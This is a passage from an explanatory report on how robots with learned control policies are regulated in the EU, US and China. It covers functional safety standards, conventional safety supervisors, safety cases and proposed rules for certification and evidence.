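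*Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), by EUROGIP, a French organization that follows occupational risks in Europe, describes the change as a reorganization of duties and says its effect will depend on what the delegated acts contain. Until those acts apply, a learned safety function must meet the existing essential requirements, but not these AI-specific additions. Manufacturers may use standards written for the AI Act to show conformity once the Commission publishes references to them.

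Some robots can still come under the AI Act's own high-risk rules. For instance, a security robot that identifies people remotely by their faces could be high-risk because of that use, even if it is mechanically safe. The duties for such uses begin on 2 December 2027.

The European Union also rewrote the AI Act's definition of a safety component. A component now fulfills a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. The Omnibus's introductory text excludes AI that only automates work or improves performance, which suggests a robot's task policy is not a safety component. But the definition also includes any component whose malfunction endangers people, and a policy that controls a heavy arm could meet that condition. The Machinery Regulation's definition covers only components sold separately, so the same policy could count as a safety component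 under one law and not the other.

### The United States and China

In the United States, no federal agency approves industrial robots before sale. The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 requires employers to keep workplaces free of recognized hazards that are likely to cause death or serious physical harm. OSHA, which enforces the act, has rules on guarding machines and locking off their power during maintenance, but no standard specifically for robots. Employers must meet these requirements, though they usually know less about a robot's control policy than its maker does.

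Voluntary standards supply most of the technical detail. ANSI/A3 R15.06 is the American version of ISO 10218, so performance levels are common in American factories even though no federal law requires them. A buyer can demand compliance in the contract, and OSHA can use a standard as evidence that an industry recognized a hazard.

After an injury, a court may have to decide whether the robot was defective. Workers' compensation laws usually prevent employees from suing their employer, so injured workers tend to sue the companies that made or installed the robot. In many states, a plaintiff who claims that the design was defective has to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the harm. Complying with a standard helps the maker's defense but rarely settles the case.

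A formal proof would help only if it concerned the cause of the accident. The Ionia lawsuit alleged that the robot had entered the wrong section of the line, and proof that its joints had stayed within their limits would not have answered that allegation. Liability has the advantage that a court can consider hazards nobody thought to specify, but only after someone has been hurt.

China's approach to humanoids has so far centered on standards. In 2023 the industry ministry issued guidelines that promoted mass production and called for work on safety. In early 2026 a standards committee under the ministry published a framework for humanoids and embodied AI, with safety and ethics as one of its six parts. Such a framework mainly organizes existing and planned standards, and doesn't give makers a test to pass or a failure rate to meet. Separately, China's product quality law makes producers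 liable for injuries that defective products cause.

### Learned safety functions and conventional supervisors

The failure-rate calculation behind a performance level leaves out software errors, so an engineer who wants to use a neural network in a safety function cannot rely on that calculation alone. For example, a network can fail to recognize gloved hands even when the hardware works perfectly.

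The technical report *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (ISO/IEC TR 5469, 2024) covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect people from AI-controlled equipment, and AI as a tool for designing safety functions. It sorts AI technology into three classes. Existing functional safety standards are enough for Class I. They are not enough for Class II, but engineers can identify other methods that fill the gap. No adequate methods are known for Class III. A small network that a verifier can check completely might fit Class II, while a VLA model that had to recognize every danger in a kitchen would probably belong in Class III.

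The technical report contains no requirements. Its planned successor, TS 22440, will have separate parts for requirements, guidance and examples. According to DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, a project notice from Germany's standards body, engineers are to use the requirements together with existing functional safety standards. BSI's *Artificial intelligence* notes that the guidance will also cover conventional safety functions that supervise AI. The part containing the examples, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, was still a committee draft in April 2026.

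For most robots today, a conventional supervisor is the easier choice because assessors already have methods for it. But the policy's quality still affects the risk. Suppose a supervisor fails dangerously at a rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, within PL d, and only a yearly test reveals the failure. If the robot runs continuously, the supervisor is not working for about 0.22% of the time on average. A policy that issues a dangerous command once every ten years would then cause an accident about once in 4,600 years. If the policy issues one every hour, almost any dangerous failure of the supervisor leads to an accident within the hour, so an accident would happen about once in 230 years.

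The supervisor also needs its own information. In an example from Stanford Law School's *World Foundation Models and the Oversight of Physical AI*, a policy and a safety layer use the same camera. If a pallet blocks the view, the safety layer may approve a movement based on the same mistake as the policy. The post suggests adding sensors, behaving cautiously when the view is blocked, or physically restricting the workspace.

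### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. It starts with an overall claim, divides it into smaller claims, and gives evidence for each. Part of a safety case for a robot arm next to a workbench might look like this:

| Claim | Evidence | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The arm stops before contact if people approach at up to 1.6 m/s and it brakes within 0.3 s | Formal proof | A mistake in the model |
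| The arm brakes within 0.3 s with a 5 kg load | Braking tests | A worn brake or a heavier part |
| The scanner and stop circuit rarely fail dangerously | Failure-rate calculation | Wrong component data |
| People in this workshop approach at up to 1.6 m/s | Recordings from the workshop | Someone running |
| The gripper rarely drops a part | Repeated trials | A new kind of part |

The proof covers one row of the table, and its usefulness depends on the braking tests and the recordings. The table lacks a claim that the scanner detects every person. A good assessor would notice the omission and ask for evidence.

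UL 4600 is an American standard for evaluating autonomous products, first published in 2020 and written mainly for driverless vehicles. Phil Koopman led its drafting. The standard requires a safety case and an independent assessment, but doesn't prescribe a technology or a minimum number of test miles. It lists hazards and common mistakes that the safety case has to address. A robot maker can follow the same method, though the case for a kitchen robot would have to address different hazards.

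UL 4600 also calls for safety performance indicators, measurements that show whether a claim still holds once the product is in use. For the workbench, one indicator could be how often the scanner records someone approaching at more than 1.6 m/s. If that happens every week, the claim about walking speed is false, even if nobody has been hurt. The operator can then recalculate the stopping distance for a higher speed before an accident occurs. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024) takes a related approach for cars and describes the evidence needed to argue that the system as a whole is safe.

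A safety case can also be well presented but poorly argued. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and 14 people died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the people preparing the Nimrod's safety case had treated the work largely as paperwork, assuming the aircraft was safe anyway because it had flown successfully for 30 years. They missed the hazard that probably caused the fire. Independent assessors help only if they look for missing hazards as well as checking the evidence for those already listed.

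### Proposals for new rules

Perlo and colleagues argue that current rules for robots are poorly suited to highly autonomous systems that keep learning, because both properties undermine existing test methods. They propose mandatory testing and certification, clearer liability and more targeted safety research. Industry standards would provide guidance until laws and international agreements, which take longer, are ready. This order is sensible because legislators would struggle to prescribe a good test for household robots before engineers have developed one. But a standard that industry writes for itself may leave out hazards that are expensive to fix, so certification would need assessors who can ask for more than the standard requires.

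The post from Stanford Law School argues for assessing the whole system, since a policy that works well alone may become dangerous with a different payload or a slower controller. It says developers should compare simulated results with real data and test rare but serious situations as well as average task completion. After every material change to the model, hardware or surroundings, someone should repeat the tests and document a decision that the robot still operates within its approved conditions.

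The Stanford proposal also calls for detailed records of sensor measurements, the policy's proposed actions, the safety layer's decisions and the robot's movements. The Machinery Regulation already requires some autonomous robots to enable recording of safety-related decisions and keep the data for a year, but only so that authorities can check conformity. The Stanford proposal would use such records to investigate near misses before anyone is injured. With VLPSA, for example, investigators could use a log to tell whether a camera missed an obstacle or the arm failed to follow a safe command.

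The post proposes that contracts divide responsibility in advance among the model developer, the hardware maker, the installer and the operator. It also calls for a list of controls and evidence for each layer of a robot, adapted to how the robot is used. It sets no failure rates or trial counts, so an assessor would still have to decide how much evidence is enough.

### Asking for too much proof, or too little

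If a regulator required proof that a household robot will never harm anyone, an honest maker could not comply, because nobody has a complete specification of harm. The rule would keep out robots that might prevent injuries, for example by lifting patients so that carers don't hurt their backs. Less honest makers might prove a weaker property and present it as the required one.

A demand for statistics can also be impossible to meet. If a regulator required 3 million hours without an injury before the first sale, no small company could collect them. A gradual release would be more practical. Fifty robots, each working 2,000 hours a year behind a fence, would accumulate 100,000 hours in a year. If none of them made a movement that would have struck a person outside its marked area, the maker could conclude with 95% confidence that such movements happen less than about once in 33,000 hours.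 The maker could then apply to use the robots without a fence in similar workplaces, at low speed and with certified stops. People would behave differently without the fence, so the operator would have to keep counting these movements.

If a regulator accepts a narrow proof as proof that the whole robot is safe, the mistake is harder to detect, because nothing looks wrong until an accident. For example, a regulator that looked only at the AEGIS theorem would have approved a filter that often failed to prevent collisions in simulation.

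European product markings could encourage the same mistake. If a robot has a built-in learned safety function, the notified body has to assess only that function, but the body's identification number appears next to the CE mark on the machine. A buyer could easily think the number means the whole robot was approved. Makers could reduce this risk by stating next to the certificate which functions the notified body examined and under what conditions.

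Regulators can ask for the kind of evidence that each safety claim allows. A joint limit has an exact specification and a well-understood model, so an assessor can reasonably ask for a proof. A hand detector has no such specification, so the evidence has to come from tests, and the robot needs a safeguard that works when the detector fails. If neither a proof nor sufficient test evidence is available, the regulator can still limit the robot's force, its speed or the places where it may work.
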